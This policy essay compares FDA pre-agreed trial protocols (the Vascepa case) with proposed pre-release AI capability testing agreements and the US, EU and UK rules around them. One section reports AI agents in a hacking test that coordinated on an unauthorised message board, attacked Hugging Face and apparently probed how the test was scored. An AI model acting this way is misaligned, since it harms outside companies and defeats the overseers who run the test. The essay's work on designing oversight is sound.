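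Amarin thought the three failed trials revealed little about its drug, Vascepa, because they tested different substances and most of their patients did not have high triglycerides. In HPS2-THRIVE, about 74% of patients had normal levels. The FDA had no safety concerns about Vascepa. Amarin had also spent more than $100 million and delayed its application by over 16 months to meet the enrolment condition for REDUCE-IT, and it expected predictability in return.

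According to the FDA, the exception worked as Congress intended. One failed trial might reflect a problem with one drug. When an advisory committee discussed ACCORD-Lipid in 2011, nine of its 13 members voted to keep Trilipix, a fenofibrate drug, on the market for use with statins. But by March 2013, three trials involving two kinds of drug had failed, and HPS2-THRIVE alone had 25,673 patients. The FDA also acted against Amarin's competitors, removing use with statins from the labels of Trilipix and Niaspan, a niacin drug, and similar trial data from the label of Lovaza, another fish-oil drug. Amarin pointed out that Trilipix and Niaspan kept that use until April 2015, about 18 months after Amarin lost its agreement.

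The two sides also disagreed about JELIS, a Japanese trial in which patients who took the active ingredient of Vascepa with a statin had 19% fewer major coronary events than patients who took a statin alone. Amarin saw this as support for its drug. The FDA objected that patients and doctors knew who was getting the treatment, and that triglycerides were only about 5% lower in the treated group. That difference was probably too small to explain the reduction in coronary events, so JELIS could not show that triglycerides were a good surrogate.

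The FDA has the better argument about whether the evidence was new, since two of the three trials reported after the 2010 amendment. But AIM-HIGH had started in 2006 and HPS2-THRIVE in 2007, so both were running when Amarin signed. The FDA and Amarin could have agreed then on what would happen to the endpoint if those trials failed. That would have given Amarin less formal certainty but a much better idea of its risk. The FDA could also have warned Amarin after AIM-HIGH failed, more than a year before the company applied. The FDA's current guidance recommends telling sponsors about a withdrawal as early as possible.

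No court decided whether Amarin or the FDA was right, because Amarin sued over its freedom to tell doctors about the ANCHOR results and did not challenge the FDA's refusal to approve the new use.

### What REDUCE-IT showed

REDUCE-IT succeeded. The trial followed 8,179 patients for a median of 4.9 years, and 17.2% of those on Vascepa had a heart attack, stroke or other major cardiovascular event, compared with 22.0% on placebo (Bhatt, 2018). Doctors would have to treat about 21 people for that long to prevent one event. An advisory committee unanimously supported approval, according to *FDA approves Amarin's Vascepa to reduce CV disease risk* (Fitzhugh, 2019). On 13 December 2019, six years after withdrawing the agreement, the FDA approved the drug for reducing cardiovascular risk.

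This result is stronger evidence for the drug than for triglycerides as an endpoint. The benefit appeared similar whatever a patient's triglyceride level was at the start or after a year, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Pure EPA in omega 3 drug cuts risk of cardiovascular events*. The FDA (2019) said in its announcement that nobody completely understands how Vascepa prevents heart attacks. The agency was therefore right to doubt that triglycerides could show whether the drug worked, even though the drug did work.

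Some cardiologists questioned the size of the benefit. The placebo contained mineral oil, and LDL ("bad") cholesterol rose more in the placebo group than in the Vascepa group. Steven Nissen worried that the oil had harmed the placebo group and made Vascepa look better, according to TCTMD's *REDUCE-IT*. Another cardiologist, Natarajan, replied that the rise in LDL was too small to explain a 25% reduction in risk.

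Doctors could still prescribe Vascepa for the unapproved use while REDUCE-IT was running, and Amarin believed most prescriptions were of this kind. But the company could not promote that use freely, so some patients who would have benefited probably did not get the drug.

A tester could likewise have good reason to stop trusting a hacking score for a model that later turns out to be harmless. If the tester reopened the agreement, the developer would lose time, as Amarin did. It would be fairer to judge that decision by what the tester knew at the time than by what the model eventually did.

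### BIO's complaint

In 2016 the FDA published a draft of its new SPA guidance for comment. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade association, sent 22 pages. BIO (2016) wanted the agency to explain more fully the term "substantial scientific issue", the statutory ground for withdrawing an agreement. It argued that the draft's examples were so broad and open to interpretation that companies might stop relying on SPA agreements to reduce the uncertainty of late-stage trials, and some might not seek one at all.

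BIO also asked the FDA to review amendments within 30 days instead of 45, because reviewers would only need to look at the changes. It asked for examples of minor changes that companies could make without permission. Otherwise, a company running a trial in many countries might have to delay small administrative corrections while waiting for the FDA's written agreement.

The final guidance contains a sentence on minor changes very close to the one BIO proposed. But the FDA kept the 45-day target and did not narrow its grounds for withdrawal. Requests for clinical trials have since declined, as BIO feared, but the FDA's published minutes do not show whether fear of withdrawal contributed.

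### An AI version of a substantial scientific issue

A developer would have the same worry if an AI agreement simply copied the FDA's phrase. In a field that changes as fast as AI, a tester could find an "improved understanding" of something almost every month. A more precise clause might read:

The tester may change a term without the developer's consent only if evidence it did not have at signing creates real doubt about which release decision the agreed test supports. The tester must give this evidence in writing and may change only the terms that the evidence affects.

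The agreement protects the developer from changes starting at signing, whereas an SPA agreement protects the sponsor once testing begins. A drug trial usually begins soon after the agreement, but an AI developer may train its model for months before the test and needs to know the terms during that time.

Under the clause, new evidence must also affect the release decision. In the invented hacking test, restrictions begin at five of the 40 networks and a hold applies above 15. If new evidence suggests that the true count is nine instead of seven, the decision stays the same, so the tester can't reopen the agreement. Six kinds of evidence show where the clause works well and where it is not enough on its own.

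### Better elicitation

Suppose that two months after the agreement is signed, researchers publish a new way of prompting models to hack. The tester tries it on last year's model, and the count rises from three networks to nine. The clause lets the tester add the technique, because the increase crosses the limit of five. If the count had risen only from one to three, the agreed method would stand.

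Techniques like this appear so often that the parties should not have to reopen the agreement for each one. They could agree at signing that the test will include any technique made public at least 30 days before testing begins, and any that the developer uses in its own products. The developer would then know in advance how the techniques will be chosen, but not exactly which ones will be used.

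A harder case is when the tester finds a better prompt after a model has passed. If the prompt gets the model into six more networks, the tester has probably found a real ability, especially if the prompt also works on networks the tester has not used before. This differs from a drug company reanalysing a failed trial until it finds a benefit, which is probably a coincidence. The agreement should let the tester act on the new prompt, but only after confirming the result on fresh tasks. It should also set a date when the search ends, or the developer could never rely on a pass.

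### Models beyond the test's range

A model can also become too capable for the test to measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR could say only that the model's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Whether this would undermine an agreement depends on the pass criterion. If the developer may release a model only if its time horizon is below eight hours, a result of "at least 16 hours" is a clear failure despite the imprecision. If the limit is 24 hours, the same result could be a pass or a failure. The parties should therefore check at signing that the pass criterion is well within the range their tasks can measure.

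They also need to allow for growth. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task AI models can complete doubles roughly every four months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a similar figure, 4.2 months, for the 80% time horizon. At four months per doubling, growth over six months is

2<sup>6/4</sup> ≈ 2.8

If the best model at signing has a time horizon of six hours, a leading model six months later would have one of about 17 hours, just beyond METR's ceiling. The estimate is sensitive to the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at only 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months over the longer period from 2019 to 2025:

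| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

These are averages for the best models. A particular model may be well above the trend, and hacking ability may grow at a different rate from the programming skills that most of METR's tasks measure.

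Under the clause, a result beyond the test's range is a good reason to reopen the agreement, because the tester can't tell which release decision it supports. But the tester and developer can foresee this problem, much as the FDA and Amarin could have foreseen that two trials might fail. When they sign, they could agree on harder reserve tasks and the score at which the tester will switch to them. An agreement without reserve tasks could treat an unmeasurable result as a failure, which would be cheaper for the tester and harsher on the developer.

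A ceiling in a shared set of tasks affects every agreement that uses those tasks. When the FDA withdraws an SPA agreement, it tries to identify other agreements that the same evidence might affect and notify their sponsors. A government tester should do the same, so that a developer in the middle of training is not the last to learn about the problem.

### Flawed tasks

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The update, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier had 50 problems when Epoch launched it in July 2025, and the corrected version has 43.

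A tester that finds faulty tasks can check whether they matter by assuming the best and worst possible results on them. Suppose four of the 40 networks turn out to be faulty, and the model broke into none of the other 36. Even if it broke into all four after the tester repaired them, its count would be four, which is still a pass. The tester can record the fault and leave the agreement alone. But if the model broke into three of the 36 sound networks, its true count could be from three to seven, so the tester needs to repair the four faulty networks and rerun the test on them.

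If 42% of the tasks had faults, about 17 of the 40 networks would be unreliable. A model that broke into none of the other 23 could have a true count anywhere from zero to 17, a range that includes counts leading to ordinary release, restricted release and a hold. Recalculating the result could not show which of these applied, so the parties would have to rebuild much of the test.

Removing tasks also changes the meaning of a limit. "No more than five correct out of 50" is 10%, but if seven tasks are removed, 10% of the remaining 43 is 4.3. A developer would want to round that up to five, but a cautious tester would want to round it down to four. The agreement should state each limit as a percentage and specify how to round the resulting number of tasks.

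### A risk the protocol leaves out

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking ability, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

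An agreement signed in the spring could easily have failed to cover this. The invented protocol counts how many of 40 practice networks a model can break into. It does not test whether the model attacks real companies without being told to, or whether many copies of it will cooperate, so a model could do both and still score within the limits.

The drafted clause does not fit this case well. The breach is new evidence, but it does not show that the agreed test measured hacking ability badly, so there is no agreed term to correct. The tester needs a separate right to raise a risk that the protocol does not cover, and the developer needs a limit on that right, because anyone can think of another danger. The parties could require evidence from an incident, or from a demonstration on the developer's model or a closely related one. A theoretical argument would not be enough to delay a release,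 though the tester could use it when negotiating the next agreement.

If an agreement omits a risk that can't yet be measured, a way to measure it may soon exist. By 1 September, OpenAI had tested whether GPT-6 Astra would go after tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. A tester could add a test like this, with its own pass criterion, without changing the original hacking result.

The breach also happened during a test, so either side must be able to stop a test at once if it endangers outsiders. Neither side should have to prove a substantial scientific issue first. The two sides can decide later whether the agreement needs to change.

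### Changed models and false statements

A drug sponsor that changes its protocol without permission loses the protection of its SPA agreement. An AI agreement can't treat every change to the model this way, because the developer signs while the model is still in training and the parties expect its abilities to change.

The important changes are those that make the agreed test unrepresentative of the product. The FDA guidance describes a similar problem with drugs that depend on a medical device, such as a diagnostic test that selects patients. The FDA may withdraw the agreement if the company alters the device after the trial starts and the change makes the results hard to interpret. If an AI developer signs an agreement for a model that works alone and then decides to sell it as a team of 100 cooperating copies, the tester would be examining one copy with one set of tools while customers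 used the whole team. The developer should have to declare such features at signing and ask for an amendment if it adds one later.

If the model changes after the test, the tester does not need to reopen the agreement, because the pass applies only to the version it tested.

False statements by the developer justify the strongest response. In an earlier example, the developer knew while negotiating the limit for a hold that a late checkpoint had broken into 14 of the 40 networks. If it had told the tester that the number was three, the tester would have agreed to the limit on false information. The drafted clause covers this case, because the tester did not have the true figure at signing. But the tester should be able to do more than correct the affected term, because otherwise a developer could lie about everything and lose only the terms where the tester caught it.

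Honest mistakes need a milder rule, and intentions are difficult to prove. The parties could ask what the tester would have agreed to if it had known the truth. If it would have agreed to the same terms, the agreement stands. If the error affected one term, the parties correct that term. If the developer withheld a result that its own records show it knew about, the tester may withdraw from the whole agreement. The developer should also have to report relevant results it gets after signing, much as the FDA expects sponsors to report scientific findings that might affect their agreements.

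### Narrow grounds or broad ones

The argument for narrow grounds is that a developer signs early to know how the tester will judge its model. If the tester can reopen the agreement whenever its understanding improves, the developer gains very little from disclosing its plans and negotiating. The tester usually decides whether the grounds apply, so vague wording favours it. Broad grounds also make political pressure easier to apply, since an official who wants to delay a release can nearly always find a new paper to cite.

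The argument for broad grounds is that a narrow clause could force a tester to clear a model using a test the tester knows is obsolete. Vascepa's safety record was good, so the public would have faced little danger if the FDA had kept its agreement with Amarin. By contrast, a model that can break into companies' networks could harm many people who had no part in the negotiation. Drafters also can't foresee every surprise. A clause written in early 2026 might have covered better prompts and faulty tasks, but probably not hundreds of agents organising an attack through a message board.

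Both arguments assume that reopening an agreement would lose much of its benefit. A developer fears broad grounds because it could lose the whole agreement, as Amarin did. If reopening usually meant replacing a few networks within a week, the developer could tolerate broader grounds. Under the earlier formula, a 50% chance of losing the entire 16-day saving leaves an expected saving of eight days, while a 50% chance of losing a quarter of it leaves 14. The parties might therefore do better to limit what reopening can change and how long it can take than to argue over the definition of a substantial scientific issue.

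### Expiry dates and scheduled amendments

With an expiry date, an outdated agreement lapses without anyone having to prove that the science has changed. The ANCHOR agreement was more than four years old when the FDA withdrew it. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow nearly 7,000-fold in that time.

The parties can estimate an expiry date from the test's range. If the tasks are reliable up to 16 hours and the best model at signing has a time horizon of four hours, the horizon can double twice before it reaches the limit, which would take about eight months at four months per doubling. A new model may be well above the trend, so the parties might keep one doubling in reserve and let the agreement expire after four months. With a doubling time of 89 days, the same calculation gives about three months.

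An agreement of three or four months may be no longer than the training run. If training overran by a few weeks, the agreement would lapse when the developer needed it, and the developer might cut its own safety work short to meet the date. A tester that regretted the terms could also delay the test until the agreement expired. Any delay that the tester causes should therefore extend the agreement by the same amount of time.

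The parties could also allow an extension if the test still works. Shortly before the expiry date, the tester would run the tasks on the most capable model already available. If that model solves fewer than half of them, the agreement continues for another two months. If it solves nearly all of them, the agreement expires, or the tester switches to the reserve tasks. This check would take some staff time, but it would show directly whether the test is obsolete, instead of predicting this from a trend.

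Scheduled amendments suit the terms that go out of date fastest. The parties might update the prompts, tools and computation budget at the start of post-training and again 30 days before the test. As in the two-step signing described earlier, the pass criteria would stay fixed and the original agreement would set the rules for later changes.

The FDA's 45-day target for amendments would be far too slow for frontier AI tests, and so would the 30 days BIO suggested. Five working days would be more realistic for a change to one part of the test. A published list of minor changes, which BIO also wanted, would reduce the number of requests.

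### Reopening only the affected part

The parties can reopen part of an agreement only if they design it in separable parts. Each domain would have its own tasks, score and pass criterion. If the tasks on web browsers were faulty, the tester could repair them without affecting the results on company networks. The test of safeguards could also be separate, so that if someone found a new way around the model's refusals, the tester would not have to measure the model's hacking ability again.

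Some terms have to be changed together. If the tester replaces ten easy networks with ten hard ones, the limit of five break-ins becomes easier to meet, even though it hasn't changed. The tester can check for this by running an older model on both versions of the test. If the older model breaks into 12 of the original 40 networks but only six of the revised 40, the revised test is harder and the limits should come down. The parties should agree in advance how to make that adjustment.

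They also need a deadline, and a result that applies if they miss it. Amarin's appeals lasted nearly a year, while the AI test in the invented example takes 22 days. The developer could win by stalling if a missed deadline led to ordinary release, and the tester could do the same if it led to a hold. A restricted release to vetted customers would be a reasonable default while the dispute continues, because the developer could earn money from the model but would still have a reason to settle. The default should be stricter for a developer that plans to publish its weights, because even a restricted release of the weights can't be reversed once somebody leaks them.

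## Who could make the agreement, and what it would bind

Restricted release works as a default only if the developer has to accept it. An SPA agreement matters to a sponsor because nobody may sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, and the agreement commits the FDA itself. A government tester that can't block a model has no such approval to give, so it can make promises only about its own work.

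### What a tester without a veto can promise

The tester could promise not to add tests. For example, once a model had completed the agreed hacking test, the tester would request no more hacking tests before release unless one of the grounds for reopening applied. This promise would be useful even in a voluntary scheme, where a developer can refuse extra tests, because refusing a government tester is awkward when customers and politicians are watching.

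The value of a deadline is easier to judge. In the earlier invented example, an agreement cut the wait after training from 38 days to 22. If the tester promised a result by day 22 and missed the date, the developer could release the model without appearing to have avoided the test.

The most valuable promise would probably be a stated conclusion, with the two sides agreeing in advance on what the tester will write for each possible result. For a model that broke into three of the 40 networks, the tester might write that the score is below the agreed limit and that it sees no reason to restrict release because of hacking ability. The developer could show this conclusion to customers, insurers and other governments. The tester should keep the wording narrow, because a company's marketing department could easily turn it into "the government says it's safe".

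In return, the developer would promise to wait for the result and carry out the agreed consequence. If it released the model anyway, the tester could end the cooperation and publish the score. A contract could also provide for damages, but money is a poor remedy once thousands of people are using a model that can break into company networks.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

By December 2026 CAISI had voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, as a framework for giving NIST access to major new models before and after release. Those two agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

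These agreements deal mainly with access, which took only five of the 38 days in the invented example. CAISI and the developer could turn one into a pre-agreed protocol by adding an annex for each model, setting out the method, the pass criteria and the tester's promises. They would not need a new law.

CAISI's position is less secure than the FDA's. In June 2026 the centre lacked formal authorisation from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A House draft published that month would have authorised it and provided $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. One of CAISI's heads resigned after only three months, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. A developer that signs an agreement in spring needs some confidence that the centre will still exist,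 with the same powers, when training ends in autumn.

### Executive Order 14409 compared with an SPA

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the leading role to a different body, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems. Under section 3, federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

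The order also told the agencies to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer may ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

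The order's provision on models under development is its closest equivalent to an SPA, since it lets a developer approach the government before training ends. But the developer asks how the government classifies its model, while a drug sponsor asks whether the FDA accepts its trial design.

| Feature | SPA | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute passed by Congress | A presidential order, which any president can revoke |
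| Who sets the standard | The FDA and the sponsor agree on it for each trial | The NSA director determines one threshold for all models |
| What the company knows | The full design and the result it needs | Whatever the government chooses to share from a classified process |
| When the company can ask | Before the trial starts | While the model is under development |
| Time limit | The FDA aims to reply in 45 days | None for the classification, and up to 30 days for access |
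| Written commitment | Required if the two sides agree | Not required |
| Later changes | Only on narrow grounds after testing begins | The order sets no limits |
| Effect of a good result | The FDA accepts the trial's agreed design when it reviews the drug | The order attaches no formal clearance |
| If the two sides disagree | Meetings and appeals within the FDA | No procedure, and no rights that a company could enforce in court |

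Presidents sometimes revoke such orders. As the Congressional Research Service notes, President Biden's 2023 order on AI contained some similar tasks, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. A developer could ask for a separate contract with more durable terms, but the agency would need legal authority to sign one.

A classified threshold also reverses the arrangement proposed for sealed tasks, where the developer knows the rules but not the questions. The developer couldn't tell whether a score of nine networks means a quick release or a month of government testing. The NSA could share the threshold with a few of the developer's staff who have security clearances. They could then plan the release, though they might not be allowed to tell their colleagues why the plan had changed.

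### The unpublished framework

The White House completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline, an official told reporters. According to The Next Web, the document is not public and its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The official would not say which metrics would apply, how the government would disclose results or when the framework would take effect, because the two sides were still working these out. The White House had consulted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and Sam Altman had visited to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models.

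The framework's metrics are still being settled with developers, and nothing in the order prevents it from including early agreements on test methods. If officials were already discussing particular future models with Altman, they may have reached some understandings of this kind, but outsiders can't tell whether these are binding.

### Whether approval has become compulsory

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section shall be construed "to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The order therefore creates no power to license models, but under section 5 it leaves intact any powers that agencies have under other laws. Section 3(c) is narrower than David Sacks's claim that the order "expressly forbids" new licensing.

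The government used one of those powers within weeks. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that a company needs an export licence for a particular product. According to Mills (2026), *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers found that users could get around the safeguards. Mills called it the first direct use of American export controls on model weights. The Congressional Research Service probably means the same episode when it refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

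An export licence governs supply to foreigners, not release at home. But frontier developers sell worldwide online, so a licence requirement can suddenly interrupt much of their business.

Some observers think the government has gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said in December that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, but it made the remark in passing and gave no examples. *United States*, a lawyer's summary by Tam from late November, described the federal approach as largely voluntary. The public evidence shows that the government can stop a model and has done so at least once, but not that every developer must wait for permission.

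Even so, a developer that fears an is-informed letter has a strong reason to get the government's view in writing first. An agreement with CAISI alone could give it little protection. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but a favourable test report from its staff would not stop the department's export officials from sending a letter, and it would bind the NSA even less. To be useful, an agreement would need written consent from each agency that might act on the same risk, or at least a promise from each to raise any objections by the date of signing.

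### The bills in Congress

Congress could give one body the power to decide. None of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026, but several would make the American system much more like the FDA's.

Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals: a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison describes no procedure for agreeing test methods before a model is finished. The last column of the table suggests where such a procedure could fit.

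| Bill | Who tests | What the government decides | Where an early agreement could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Whether to block a dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards | Between the developer and its verifier, with the regulator's written consent |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Whether to approve each advanced model before release | Between the developer and the regulator, which would say what evidence it will accept |
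| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Whether the model meets government safety standards, and whether to block it | Between the developer and the evaluators, who would settle how the standards apply to a particular model |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug regulation, because the developer would need approval and could ask the regulator to commit in advance. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier could agree to a test, but the government would not have to accept its conclusion. The version introduced in July let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's activities in an emergency and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer would want to know whether passing its verifier's test would affect a later decision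 by the Secretary to suspend or restrict its activities.

In practice, early agreements would work best under the SAFE AI Act. Evaluators inside the company would know the training schedule and could see checkpoint results, so the developer would find it harder to negotiate a favourable limit by hiding a high score. But the draft also requires testing before a developer deploys a model internally, so the parties would have to finish the protocol before the company's own engineers started using the model, which may be weeks before a public launch.

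Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. Test methods written into the law would be obsolete before anyone used them. Congress would do better to require a written protocol for each model and leave the tasks, tools and computation budgets to the tester.

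In his legislative outline of 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments before developers train advanced models or deploy them internally, along with outside evaluators who have "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams. Another good time to sign the agreement would be during the assessment before training, when the developer and tester could agree on the domains and pass criteria.

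### Deadlines and default release

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September 2026, would give the government 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

Under that rule, early preparation would protect the public as well as the developer. In the invented example, the 38-day wait without an agreement would overrun the first 30 days, while the 22-day wait with one would fit. For the slower test discussed earlier, the wait would be 64 days without an agreement and 48 with one. The tester would need the extension in both cases, but only the agreement would let it finish before the developer could release the model by default.

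Default release gives the developer a reason to delay. The developer could take a week to provide working access, or dispute the choice of test harness until the deadline passed. The 30 days should start when the tester can run the model, and should exclude any delay the developer causes. An agreement made during training could settle both points.

Under default refusal, by contrast, a tester with too few staff could hold back a harmless model by not reviewing it. The tester would also have less reason to negotiate early, because it would lose nothing by waiting. A law that required approval, like the MONITOR Act, would therefore probably need to oblige the tester to meet a developer that asks for an early agreement, as the SPA statute obliges the FDA to do.

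### Other authorities and the next Congress

A federal agreement might still leave a developer exposed to action by other authorities. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system after certain incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department would have to consult Commerce but would not need its consent, so it could shut down a model a month after CAISI cleared it. A shutdown may be right if the model has caused an incident, since an agreement about a test should not protect a developer from the consequences of what happens in the real world.

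States are also passing their own laws. According to Tam, California requires a published safety framework, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from adding some such obligations, but the revised version would keep more protective state laws, according to Trahan's November summary. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three bills they compare would override stronger state laws. A developer could reuse the evidence from an agreed federal test for a state audit, but the state would not have to accept it.

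The proposed bills will lapse if they have not passed when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects some bipartisan openings but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). For now, a developer that wants an early agreement has to rely on voluntary arrangements.

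### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has more legal power over frontier models than any American tester. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and, if necessary, restrict them or withdraw them from the European market. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act.

A developer that signs the code writes its own safety framework, with measurable levels of risk and criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. It sends the framework to the Commission's AI Office, then sends a report on each model before putting it on the market. The AI Office receives something like a set of pass criteria in advance, but it does not sign the framework or promise to accept a model that meets those criteria. The developer can also update the framework.

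The notification deadline would suit an early agreement. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training computation will pass 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, and it may know that well before training ends. The AI Office could use the notice to open talks on test methods.

A power in Article 93 of the AI Act resembles an SPA agreement more closely. If the Commission identifies a serious risk and the developer offers measures to reduce it, the Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer then has a formal assurance from the body that could restrict its model. But that assurance comes after the Commission has identified a risk, and it covers remedies, not the design of a test. The EU would probably need new guidance, and perhaps a change in the law, before the AI Office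 could commit itself to a test method in the same way.

UK AISI has a suitable working method but no power to stop a release. It already writes and approves a plan for its experiments before it gets access to a model. The plan is an internal document, so the institute could change it without breaking a promise to the developer. If UK AISI shared the parts that don't reveal its tasks, and both it and the developer signed them, they would have a voluntary pre-agreed protocol with little extra work.

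### One agreement for several governments

Developers usually release a model in many countries at once, and three separate hacking tests would waste time. Governments could instead share one test, using a common technical document that specifies the tasks, test harness, elicitation, scoring and number of attempts. Each government would then add its own pass criteria and consequences. If the model broke into nine of the 40 networks, the United Kingdom and the EU would both accept that count, but the United Kingdom might allow an ordinary release while the EU required restrictions.

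Drug regulators do something similar on a smaller scale. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency can advise a company on the same trial in parallel, with joint discussions, but each agency gives its own answer. The AI testers have less to build on because the International Network's members have still not agreed on how to test complete AI systems.

American secrecy would make sharing harder. The NSA could apply a classified threshold to a score that everyone had helped to measure. It might share that threshold with British intelligence, a close partner, but would be less likely to share it with the European Commission. Export controls could also require a developer to get a licence before giving a model's weights to a foreign tester, although in some cases the tester could avoid this by working through the developer's servers.

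The governments would also have to agree on rules for reopening the agreement. If the United States found a fault in four tasks and told only the developer, the EU and the United Kingdom would keep relying on a score that the United States knew was wrong. Any shared agreement should require each tester to tell the others about evidence that affects the common method, even if the tester can't reveal how it got that evidence.

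### One body that sets and applies the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, which leaves no independent expert to catch a mistake. It proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres work mainly for the government under contracts that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

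The FDA also sets and applies its own standards, so having one body do both can work. But drug sponsors can read the FDA's guidance, appeal its decisions and present their data to advisory committees. A pre-agreed protocol would give AI developers some of this protection, because the tester would have to put its standard in writing before seeing the score. It would not stop the developer and the tester from agreeing on a bad standard that suited them both.

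An outside assessor would help with that, especially if it reviewed the tasks and limits before the parties signed. The federation concedes that an extra body adds time and cost, but a review during training would add less delay than one afterwards. However, the research centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. Lincoln Laboratory's staff might readily tell the NSA that a task is faulty, but they would find it harder to resist a sponsor that wanted a particular model held back.

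### Industry influence and political pressure

An early agreement moves an important argument about testing from the end of the process to a private meeting months before release, when there is no alarming test score for journalists or legislators to ask about. The developer's staff know the model better than the tester's staff do, and they will return next quarter to negotiate over another model. A tester that wants continued access has a reason to accommodate them. This is a common route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

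Developers already try to shape the general rules. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, October 2026) criticised a draft law that Anthropic had circulated among legislators. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it was under existing law. Anthropic is among the developers that talk most about catastrophic risk, so a tester should not assume that a safety-minded company will propose a demanding test.

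Private verifiers could be more exposed to pressure from developers than a public body. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think-tank paper in favour of mandatory vetting, treats CAISI and independent verification organisations as two of the best options. If developers choose and pay their verifier, a verifier that insists on a hard test may lose the contract to one that doesn't. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required Congress's audit office to report each year on the verifiers' independence. Those reports might reveal a pattern across models but would come too late to fix the testing of any one of them.

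A White House angry with a developer could also apply pressure the other way, by telling the tester to demand impossible limits or delay signing. The tester could reduce both dangers by having different people negotiate the limits and run the test, and by keeping a record of every proposal from either side. It could also start from standard limits for each domain and require a written reason for any departure, which would make unusually lenient or harsh terms easy for a later investigator to find.

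### Whether the tester would have enough staff

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 came out 42 days after Opus 4.7. If five developers each released models at that rate, they would release about 43 a year. CAISI had completed only a little over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026. If each agreement took 30 staff-days, the invented figure used earlier, preparing agreements for 43 models would take about 1,290 staff-days, or six people working full time for a year. If developers abandoned four in every ten models before release, the tester would have to prepare about 72 agreements to cover the 43 released, which would take ten people.

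Ten salaries would be a small part of the $100 million a year in the June draft. It would be harder to hire ten people who can design a hacking test that isn't trivial for a frontier model, because the developers want the same people and can pay them far more. Running the tests and reading the results would take many more staff than preparing them.

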